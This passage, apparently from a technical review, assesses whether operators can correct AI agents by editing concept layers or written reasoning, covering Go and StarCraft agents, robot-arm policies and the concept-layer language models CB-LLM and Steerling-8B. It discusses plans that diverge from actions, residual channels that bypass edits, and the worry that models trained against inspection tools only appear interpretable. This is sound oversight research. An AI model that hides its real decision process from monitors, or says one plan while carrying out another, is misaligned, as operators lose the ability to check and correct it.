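The missing game, Pong, would have been the most informative. After training on 1,000 labelled states, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum return while its predictor got 65% of the concept values wrong. A designer who checked only the return would miss this problem in the values an operator reads. With 5,000 labelled states, the error fell to 24% and the return hardly changed. Many of the mistakes may be near misses, since a Pong concept can take up to 704 values and only an exact match counts as correct. But the head had learned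 to win with wrong values, and nobody has tested how it acts when given the correct ones.

### A Go player's unnamed concepts

The agent in *Prism* needs neither a list of concepts nor labels. A network first learns to play Go on a small 7 × 7 board, representing each position internally as 128 numbers. A standard clustering method then puts positions with similar numbers together, forming 64 groups that serve as the concepts. A new decision head learns to choose a move using only the number that identifies the position's group.

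Overriding the concept changed the chosen move in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. In at least half of the positions, at least four of the five replacement concepts changed the move.

The design makes a result like this almost inevitable. The head receives only the group's number, so overriding it changes the move unless the head selects the same move for both groups in that position. The 69.4% therefore mainly measures how much the head's moves vary between groups, and it would be high even if the groups meant nothing to a Go player.

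Nobody can make an oracle edit to this agent either, because the correct value of "C16" is whichever group the clustering assigns. A passenger can look at the road to check whether a light is red, but has nothing to check "C16" against and so could not notice that it was wrong.

Studying the positions in each group might suggest a name for it, but the groups are not very stable. Repeated clustering of the same data from different random starting points produced groupings that agreed with a score of 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. A more lenient measure gave 0.59. Some structure persists between runs, but a name that fits C16 in one run may not fit any group in the next.

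The win rates don't reliably show that the concepts are meaningful either. Another agent in the same paper placed every position it met in a single group, so its head always received the same concept. It still won 98% of its games against the same opponent, a Go program called GnuGo. Beating GnuGo on such a small board evidently doesn't require concepts that distinguish one position from another.

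The method failed on Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on where the ball is heading, and the clustering grouped similar-looking frames that required opposite moves. Raman and colleagues designed their selection method to avoid this kind of confusion.

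### Naming a StarCraft team's concepts afterwards

Sun and colleagues named their StarCraft team's concepts after training the team. Each of a unit's 16 concepts helps to reconstruct what the unit observes. The researchers matched 11 parts of the observation to 11 different concepts so that the concepts' total effect on the reconstruction of their matched parts was as strong as possible.

This procedure assigns a concept to every part of the observation, even if no concept represents that part well. When a concept tracks two enemies at once, the procedure also names it after only one of them.

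The researchers then set one concept at a time to absent or present for entire games. The unedited team won every game. Each figure below comes from ten games.

| Concept's assigned name | Fixed as absent | Fixed as present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Own state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
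| Last action | 60% | 90% |
| Unit type | 80% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The concepts clearly influence play, but ten games are too few to rank most of them. A 60% win rate over ten games is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

The names do not help an operator predict these results. The five enemies are all units of the same type, yet the team lost every game when "enemy 3" was fixed as absent and won seven of ten when "enemy 5" was.

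A drop in the win rate also cannot confirm that a concept is named correctly. A better test would fix "enemy 1" as present and record whether the units attack or avoid that enemy, like the test that forced the tag robots' Strategy concept to "left". The published results give only the win rates.

Fixing a concept only selects one of two vectors, as in concept embedding models. The unit computes both vectors from its observations, so the head's input still changes from moment to moment. The concepts of all the units also feed into a shared summary that determines how much weight each concept gets, so editing one concept can change the influence of the others.

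Sun and colleagues offer some direct evidence for one of the names. They followed one unit's "enemy 1" concept through a game. Its value fell as the enemy moved away, rose again when the enemy came close, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. The concept seems to be about that enemy, at least for this unit in this game. But its value also depends on distance, which is not part of the name, so an operator who set it to "present" for a distant enemy might be telling the unit that the enemy is near.

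### Names with learned meanings

Some methods name a concept in advance but let the agent learn part of its meaning. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses relations such as "left of" and "close by" as its concepts. A language model supplies a general definition of each relation. Training then adjusts the definition to increase the agent's reward, while an extra term in the loss keeps it close to the original.

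The adjustment is useful because the same word needs different meanings in different games. In Kangaroo, the agent might have a rule to go right if it is left of a ladder. This only makes sense if the ladder is on the same floor, so the learned concept is active along the floors. In the skiing game, "left of" the flags is active in a diagonal region above them, so the agent starts to steer before it reaches them.

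These learned meanings could mislead an operator who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words. The operator might set "left of ladder" to true while the kangaroo is on a different floor, and the rule would then send it towards a ladder it can't reach. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in the strength of the loss term. If it is too strong, the agent is stuck with a general definition that may earn less reward, and if it is too weak, the concept may lose its meaning altogether. Their agents also have a second policy that acts directly on the pixels. Like a residual channel, this policy can pass on information that editing a relation does not correct.

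A fairer test of steering with discovered concepts would match them to human names, enter the true values and check whether the results improve. *Digging Deeper* (2026) does this for classifiers. Its method finds finer concepts within those people supplied and matches them to named concepts with known labels. Correcting the discovered concepts often made the classifier more accurate, but correcting some had no effect or made it less accurate, possibly because the method's labels contained errors.

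Researchers could run a similar test on the StarCraft team, since the game records where every enemy is and whether it is alive. They could train a concept to match one of these facts, correct the concept when a unit gets it wrong, and measure which enemies the unit attacks and how often the team wins.

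## Editing the written reasoning of a robot arm

Some robot policies write a few sentences describing the scene and their next movement before they act. A person can correct such a policy by editing those sentences instead of overwriting a number.

These policies are vision-language-action models. Each is a network trained first on pictures and text from the internet, then on recorded demonstrations to produce motor commands. Most go directly from a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", to a movement. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one to write out its reasoning first.

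The model restates the task, lists a plan and identifies the current step. It then writes a simple movement, such as "move left", and the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. It produces the motor commands only after writing all of this.

The researchers generated the training text automatically for 60,000 demonstrations. A program labeled each movement by comparing the arm's position with its position four steps later, so "move left" in the training text means that the arm did move left. Google's Gemini then wrote the plans and the reasons for each movement. Gemini was given the movements first, so its reasons are plausible explanations and not a record of what the person controlling the arm was thinking.

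### Like a concept layer, but not a bottleneck

The text resembles a concept layer because it describes in ordinary words what the policy perceives, and a person can change those words before the policy acts. In one failure, the robot was supposed to pick up a screwdriver, but its text gave the position of a hammer. An operator could read that mistake and correct it.

Unlike a concept layer, the text isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so it can include an object that no designer thought of. But one object may come up in several sentences, and an operator who corrects only one of them leaves the policy with a contradictory description.

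The text is not a strict bottleneck either. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe their policy with the formula

P(A, R | V, L) = P(A | V, L, R) × P(R | V, L)

Here V is the image, L the instruction, R the written reasoning and A the actions. The last factor covers writing the text, and the one before it covers choosing the actions. The actions depend on V and L as well as R, so the image and the instruction act like a residual channel that editing the text does not change. A robot arm would hardly work without this channel, because a few dozen words can't specify exactly where to close the gripper.

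In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define a stricter ideal for driving models. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows. They consider this impractical to train for directly, so they reward the model when its image, text and action are consistent. Consistency is necessary for the ideal but not sufficient, because a model could choose its action from the image alone and write text that happens to match.

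Zawalski and colleagues also accept that their model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found its text and actions usually agreed. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

### Whether a policy uses its text

Yin and colleagues tested whether deleting a robot's written reasoning makes it perform worse. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Their policy succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with the text and 96.5% without it, which suggests that the policy does not rely on the text.

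Random text had a much larger effect, lowering average success to 85.1% and success on the LIBERO-Goal tasks from 96.8% to 60.2%. The policy evidently uses the text. When the instruction is correct, the text probably repeats much of what the instruction and image already provide, so removing it does little harm. Deleting the text is therefore a poor test of whether editing it would change what the robot does.

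Deleting the text also made this policy eight times as fast. A designer who looked only at speed and success rates would have good reason to delete it, but the operator could then no longer correct the robot by editing the text.

Another policy depends much more on the text it writes. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a plan once per episode and a short progress note before each group of eight movements. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered the success rate by 40 to 45 percentage points. But a version trained without any plan scored only 1.3 points lower on one group of tasks, so a policy can learn to rely on a plan even when training without one would work almost as well.

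A model's performance can improve without its written reasoning improving. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare, on 200 examples, the reasoning a driving model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning, the model often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse.

DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing the task and, to a small extent, for writing in the correct format. The reward did not depend on the text's content, so the words could drift from their ordinary meanings as long as the robot succeeded. This would be a written form of leakage. A penalty for straying too far from the policy's earlier behaviour presumably limits it.

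### Correcting a robot in plain language

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on a real robot arm in 2024. They chose the tasks that were hardest for their policy: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up unfamiliar objects, and picking up any object that wasn't yellow. Without corrections, the policy succeeded 32% of the time.

An operator could then interrupt the robot once per episode with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to account for the remark, and the robot continued with the new text, which stayed fixed for five steps. The robot's success rate rose to 80%.

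The tag-playing robots needed corrections at every step, but five steps may be enough for the arm because the correction changes what happens next. For example, once the arm is moving towards the screwdriver, the policy may be more likely to name the right object the next time it writes its text.

The researchers gave the same kind of help to OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, two policies that do not write reasoning, by having ChatGPT work the operator's remark into their instructions. Neither policy improved as much, which suggests that the help was more effective when there was reasoning to edit.

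The gain of 48 percentage points reflects more than the effect of an edit. A person chose the right moment to step in and supplied information that the policy had missed, and ChatGPT could rewrite any part of the text. The instruction was also correct throughout, so the edited text never conflicted with it.

### When the instruction names the wrong object

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the instruction and the reasoning conflict. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each group of ten movements. They gave it an instruction that named the wrong object and measured how much success the correct reasoning could restore.

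This requires tasks whose goal can't be inferred from the image. In the LIBERO-Long group, for example, eight of the nine scenes each appear in only one task, so a policy could learn to recognise the task from the scene. If it then succeeded despite a wrong instruction, it might have relied on the image.

The researchers therefore used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in the same scene with the same objects. The robot may have to turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the wine bottle on the rack, and the image is compatible with all of these goals. When the instruction is wrong, the correct goal appears only in the supplied reasoning.

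The policy itself wrote the correct reasoning. Each time it was due to write, the researchers gave it the current image and the correct instruction, and kept the text it produced. They then had it choose its movements from the image, the wrong instruction and that text. For comparison, they also let the policy write its reasoning from the wrong instruction.

The table shows how often the robot completed the intended task. Each condition had 600 episodes, or 60 per task.

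| Task | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction, policy's own reasoning | Wrong instruction, correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 3% | 90% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 97% | 10% | 85% |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 97% | 0% | 72% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 98% | 30% | 93% |
| Open the middle drawer | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 98% | 10% | 62% |
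| Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 93% | 0% | 30% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 98% | 13% | 33% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% | 48% | 67% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 92% | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 97.3% | 11.5% | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and all ten tasks improved. If the reasoning made no difference, each task would be equally likely to get better or worse, and all ten would improve in only one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) experiments on average. Trinh and colleagues chose their statistical test, which paired results by task, before running this condition.

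The researchers had also predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below that of the runs with a correct instruction, because they expected the correct reasoning to recover nearly everything. The actual gap was 38.0 points. The reasoning recovered only about 56% of the success lost to the wrong instruction, and the researchers report their prediction as falsified.

The repair was also more uneven than the average suggests. It was nearly complete on the stove task, but the robot still failed nine times out of ten on the task with the wine bottle and the rack. The text described the right goal in both cases, so an operator could not have told from it which correction would work.

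Because the robot depends on the text, wrong reasoning can also mislead it even when the instruction is right, so access to the text needs protection.

### What may lie behind the gap

The most likely cause of the gap is that the wrong instruction still reaches the part of the policy that chooses the movements. A conflict between the instruction and the reasoning might also confuse the policy, whatever the two texts refer to. Trinh and colleagues suggest testing this with a reworded instruction that doesn't contradict the reasoning.

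The researchers' method of inserting text may also have affected the results. It duplicated the markers around the reasoning, which does not happen in normal use. In a check at a single moment, reinserting the policy's own text changed its first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest component. The researchers did not measure how this affects success. The markers contain no information about the goal, so duplicating them can't explain why the robot returned to the right one, but it could have made the improvement larger or smaller.

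Supplying the correct reasoning also removed the wrong reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Removal alone seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because it would leave the robot with no input that specified the right goal. Many of the wrong instructions referred to objects that were not in the scene, so the correct reasoning might help less when the robot could carry out the wrong instruction.

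As a way to fix a wrong instruction, this method has the same weakness as the oracle edits to the tag-playing robots. The researchers needed the correct instruction to produce the correct reasoning, and giving the robot that instruction would have restored success to 97.3%. They also replaced the text before every group of movements, up to 30 times per episode. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the text influences the robot than it is for editing as a repair. It covers one policy in simulation, whereas the smaller 2024 test was closer to how a person would use such a system.

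### Changing one concept in a manipulation task

ConceptTree, a system by Wen and colleagues, allows more precise edits than rewriting text does, because its decision tree chooses the robot arm's next skill from named concepts alone. A separately trained controller then carries out the skill, using the camera image for details such as the exact position of a handle. The image therefore can't override an edited concept when the skill is chosen, though it might in a policy that writes its reasoning.

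In one example, the robot had to heat bread. The bread was already in the microwave, but the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. The concept "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578 for counting the bread as inside. Changing the value to 1 switched the selected action to closing the door.

An operator could easily miss such a fault. Anyone who reads values above 0.5 as "yes" would correctly take 0.555 to mean that the bread was inside. In another task, the tree's threshold for counting a cabinet door as open is only 0.29. An operator therefore needs to see the tree's thresholds as well as the names and values of the concepts.

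The tree can also use concept values from the previous step. This helps because a closed microwave with bread inside looks much the same before and after heating. With the earlier values, the system completed an average of 84.6% of the bread task before its first wrong choice, compared with 35.7% without them. But an operator may then have to correct what the robot perceived one step earlier.

Wen and colleagues find the concept to edit by starting from the correct skill. They look for the path through the tree that leads to this skill and shares the most questions with the path actually taken. The concept to edit is the one tested where the two paths separate. This helps diagnose a mistake, but an operator who already knows the correct skill could just tell the robot to perform it. If the fault lies in the tree's rules, the method could also single out a concept whose value is correct. Changing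 that value would produce the right skill, but the new value would be false.

The paper only illustrates such edits, with one successful example for each of its four tasks.

The main experiment could not show whether edits help the robot finish more tasks. Whenever the system chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot perform the correct skill before continuing. This let them test the later choices in each episode, but the robot never had to continue from the results of its mistakes or of an edit.

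Edits would be most useful in the coffee task, where the system completed an average of only 37.1% of the steps before its first mistake. In a separate test with deeper trees, giving more weight to skill prediction in the training loss raised this figure from 44.0% to 80.4%. The same change made the system worse at a task with a cola can, and the researchers warn that too much weight can distort the concepts. Some of the improvement on coffee may therefore come from leakage, which edits could remove.

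## Language models with a built-in concept layer

A robot policy that writes out its reasoning still receives the camera image and the instruction, so both can influence its actions even after someone edits a sentence of that reasoning. Two projects have instead built named concepts into the language model, immediately before the step that selects the output words.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in a text, it computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarises the context. A final layer then scores every token in the vocabulary, and higher scores become higher probabilities. The concept layer goes between the hidden state and this final layer, which acts as the decision head.

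A model with a strict bottleneck would write very poor text. After "The striker missed a", the concept "sport" can favour words about sport, but it can't help the model choose between "penalty" and "chance", and it contains no information about grammar or the previous sentence. No realistic list of concepts covers everything needed to predict the next word, so both projects keep a residual channel. This carries the usual risk that the head relies on the channel and ignores the concepts.

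### Keeping the topic out of the residual channel

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained a separate version on each of four text collections, using the collection's category labels as concepts. The news version has one neuron each for world, sport, business and technology.

Training rewards the model for predicting the next token and for activating the correct concept neuron. To keep the same information out of the residual channel, a small linear classifier, used only during training, learns to predict the category from that channel alone. Training also pushes the channel towards values that make the classifier give every category the same probability, which is 25% each for the four news categories.

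Like the whitening in the tag-playing robots, this can leave information about the topic in the channel in a form that no weighted sum can recover. But the decision head is also linear, so it has limited ability to use that information directly.

To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, and had it write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen category. If the edits had no effect, the average success rate would be one divided by the number of categories.

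| Text | Success if edits had no effect | Success without the extra training | Success with it | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama | Perplexity, concept model with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

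The extra training made steering much more reliable. Without it, edits on news and encyclopedia entries succeeded two to three times as often as chance. Only the film review results were close to random, although Sun and colleagues describe all of these results that way.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, here the original Llama. Sun and colleagues consider the differences small because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500, but perplexity doubled on the Yelp reviews compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On the film reviews, the extra training raised it from 59.2 to 116.2. Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of quality because repetitive text is easy to predict.

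The value of 100 is probably far outside the neuron's normal range. The concept loss turns the neurons' values into probabilities, and a lead of 10 over the others already gives a category a probability above 99.9%, so training does little to widen the gap further. The edit therefore works more like a switch than a correction. With a linear head, it adds a fixed bonus to the score of each word associated with the category, at every position. Once the model has written "goalkeeper", the context is also about football, which helps keep the rest of the text on topic.

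The researchers also trained a chatbot with four concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless reply and toxic reply. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy. The operator steers it by editing the two reply concepts, and its replies followed these edits 91% of the time. Setting "toxic reply" instructs the model, like overwriting a robot's Target, whereas changing "harmful request" would correct how the model had classified the request. The 91% therefore doesn't measure whether correcting a misclassified request would improve the reply.

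### Removing a complaint about prices

The same paper also describes text classifiers without a residual channel, including one that labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative using 248 concepts that ChatGPT proposed. Removing the concept "overpriced" changed its prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices.

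The researchers' labelling method complicates this result. ChatGPT had proposed separate concepts for positive and negative reviews, and the researchers set each concept's label to zero in reviews of the opposite kind. A positive review that mentions high prices is therefore labelled as not mentioning them, so "overpriced" means something closer to "a bad review that mentions price". This step raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the ordinary model's 97.8%. Some of that gain may come from the labels now containing information about whether the review is positive or negative.

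### Steerling-8B

The second project works with far more concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

Steerling has 33,732 supervised concepts, which the researchers named before training. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text. About 33,600 of the concepts describe a passage's topic, about 80 describe its tone, and most of the rest mark references to demographic groups.

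In a small study of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words most typical of each concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This suggests that the automatic names are generally sensible.

The model also learns 101,196 "discovered" concepts during training without labels. Guide Labs interprets them afterwards from the words each one promotes most (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*).

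Each concept has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns, and an activation between 0 and 1. The concept layer multiplies each direction by its activation and splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = supervised part + discovered part + residual

The residual is what remains after subtracting the first two parts. The decision head is linear, so a token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, and anyone can calculate how much each concept adds.

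Suppose, for example, that the hidden state h is (3, 1), the direction for "sport" is (2, 0) and its activation is 0.9. The supervised part is then (1.8, 0). If the discovered part is (0.7, 0.6), the residual is (0.5, 0.4). If the score for the word "goal" is the first number in h, it starts at 3. Setting the activation of "sport" to 0 and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score by 1.8, to 1.2.

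Suppose instead that the concept predictor had nearly missed the topic and given "sport" an activation of 0.1. The supervised part would be (0.2, 0), but the residual would grow to (2.1, 0.4). The score for "goal" would still be 3, so the model would write the same word whether or not the predictor recognised the concept. Setting "sport" to 0 would now lower the score only to 2.8, because the residual would contain most of the information about sport.

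In Steerling, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state unless someone edits them. This is very different from a strict bottleneck, where a wrong concept value can cause a wrong answer. Training randomly drops part of the residual and sometimes replaces predicted concepts with their labels, which puts some pressure on the model to use its concepts.

Guide Labs' earlier description, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, does not include a residual. Madsen and colleagues kept one because training smaller models of about 1.5 billion parameters without it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, and guessing gives 25%.

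### Adding a direction

The edits in earlier sections mostly overwrote a concept's value. Steerling's main method instead adds the concept's direction to the hidden state, at every position that is still blank:

new hidden state = old hidden state + γ × direction

The researchers first scale the direction to length 1, and γ sets the strength of the edit. The same strength would affect the words of some concepts much more than those of others, so the researchers adjust γ for each concept. For example, if one unit of a direction raises the score of its top word by 0.5 and the target is a rise of 5, γ is 10.

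The model adds the direction at several successive layers, all before the concept layer. The later layers can then adapt the rest of the hidden state to the new topic, including the residual, which overwriting a concept value would leave unchanged. But those layers also transform the added direction, so the operator no longer knows its exact effect in advance. The operator also doesn't set the concept to a specific value, because the concept predictor has to detect the change. In the first version, the activation stayed near zero for about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, however strongly the direction was added.

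Suppressing a concept takes more care than reversing the sign of its contribution, because subtracting the contribution also raises the score of every word the concept had made less likely. When the researchers did this for "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore subtract the concept's direction from the hidden state and lower the scores of only the words the concept makes more likely.

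### Steering scores and fluency

Another language model, from Mistral, rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for its quality. The researchers combined the two scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An earlier test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used 100 concepts and 20 prompts. The technical report used 72 concepts and one fixed prompt, so scores can be compared only within each test.

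| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Report, first version | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Report, first version | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Report, first version | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Report, after further training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

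Steering clearly makes the chosen concept appear in the text, but the average concept scores with steering are much closer to weak evidence of the concept than to strong. They range from 0.783 to 1.247, where 1 means weak or indirect evidence and 2 means strong evidence.

Nguyen concludes that steering controls text without seriously reducing its quality, but Nguyen's test did not compare steering with prompting. In the report's test, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt produced much better text and a higher combined score than steering did. Steering almost caught up after the model was trained further, but the report doesn't give a prompting score for this later model, which might also follow prompts better.

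The further training included four short phases that trained the model to respond to added directions. One loss rewarded increases in the concept's activation, and another rewarded choosing words typical of the concept. In a shorter comparison run, these phases raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. The first version had a concept score of 1.072, so most of the improvement in that score came from the rest of the further training.

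### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score:

share = (|supervised| + |discovered|) / (|supervised| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The average was 85.1% for the first version, 87.6% after further training and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. These figures do not measure how much the named concepts contribute, because they count supervised and discovered concepts together. Training pushes the discovered part to reproduce whatever part of the hidden state the supervised concepts leave out. The discovered part is therefore much like a second residual channel for an operator who edits by name.

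The formula also ignores the signs of the contributions. Suppose the supervised part adds 6 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1. The score is 2, and the residual accounts for half of it. But the formula gives the concepts a share of 11/12, or 92%, because it adds the sizes of their contributions even though they mostly cancel out.

The supervised and discovered parts may also share some information. If the discovered part also indicates that a text is about sport, setting the named sport concept to 0 will not remove the topic. The researchers penalise correlation between the two parts. Their measure of this correlation fell from 1.907 to 1.546 with further training, then rose to 2.863 in the version that follows instructions.

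### Does the model only look interpretable?

By February 2026, Guide Labs was presenting Steerling as a model whose concepts explain and control its output. In *simulus shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. simulus called this kind of training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tools people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the results the tool is meant to find, while making its decisions through computation the tool doesn't detect.

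The objection is too strong as a claim about edits. Steerling's concepts contribute directly to the token scores, so changing them changes the text, unlike changing labels that a network only outputs beside its answer. The names also seem to fit. For a random sample of the supervised concepts, a language model compared each name with the words that the concept's direction makes more likely, and rated the match 3.73 out of 5 on average. This was before Steerling had been trained on steering, and no loss had yet trained the match directly.

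But the objection is stronger for text that nobody has edited. By the time the concept layer reads the hidden state, the network has already computed everything the head will receive. The concept layer only divides it up, and the "sport" example shows that a wrong division can produce the same word. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, gives a score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, where 50% is chance. This is good evidence that the model can recognise topics, but it could do so accurately without using that recognition to choose its words.

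Successful steering also doesn't prove that a model uses a direction the same way without steering, particularly after the practice phases. Training a model to write about sport whenever someone adds a certain direction shows that the direction can control the topic, but the model may not use it in the same way when it writes about sport unprompted.

The release announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the residual matters little for those tasks, but the model still had its discovered concepts. It would be more informative to remove those as well, or to replace the supervised concepts with those of another passage, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Zabounidis and colleagues ran a similar test with random concepts on bird photographs and found a hidden dependence on the residual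 channel.

### From topics to actions

Neither project tested its model on a task with several steps and consequences. The concept model based on Llama wrote passages of 100 tokens and single chatbot replies, and Steerling wrote continuations of 128 tokens in the report's test. Madsen and colleagues mention correcting an agent's decisions mid-task only as a future possibility. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) is somewhat closer to practical use because it suppresses the concepts behind harmful text, such as instructions for explosive devices, though the result is still a change in the text the model writes.

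Writing resembles an agent's actions in that each word changes the context for the next. In the steering tests, an edit can keep its effect for about a hundred tokens as the context changes. However, nothing outside the text responds to what the model writes, and the model has no goal that a badly timed edit could make it miss.

Changing the topic is also different from correcting a fact. Suppose a language model handles refunds for a shop and misreads a ten-day-old order as too old to qualify. Adding the direction for "refund policy" would probably make the model write more about refunds, but it would not correct the error. The agent needs a concept such as "order within the refund period", whose value an operator can check against the order. Steerling's concepts are almost all topics, because their labels describe passages of text.

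A loss of fluency could also matter more in an agent, because a payment system may reject a command with one wrong character, while a reader can usually understand an awkward sentence. Suppressing the words associated with an action might not stop the agent from carrying it out under another description.

An agent test should also include prompting, the baseline that did so well on Steerling. An operator who notices the mistake about the order could tell the agent the correct date in the prompt. Editing the concept would have to lead to more correct refunds than prompting does, or work when the agent ignores what it reads.
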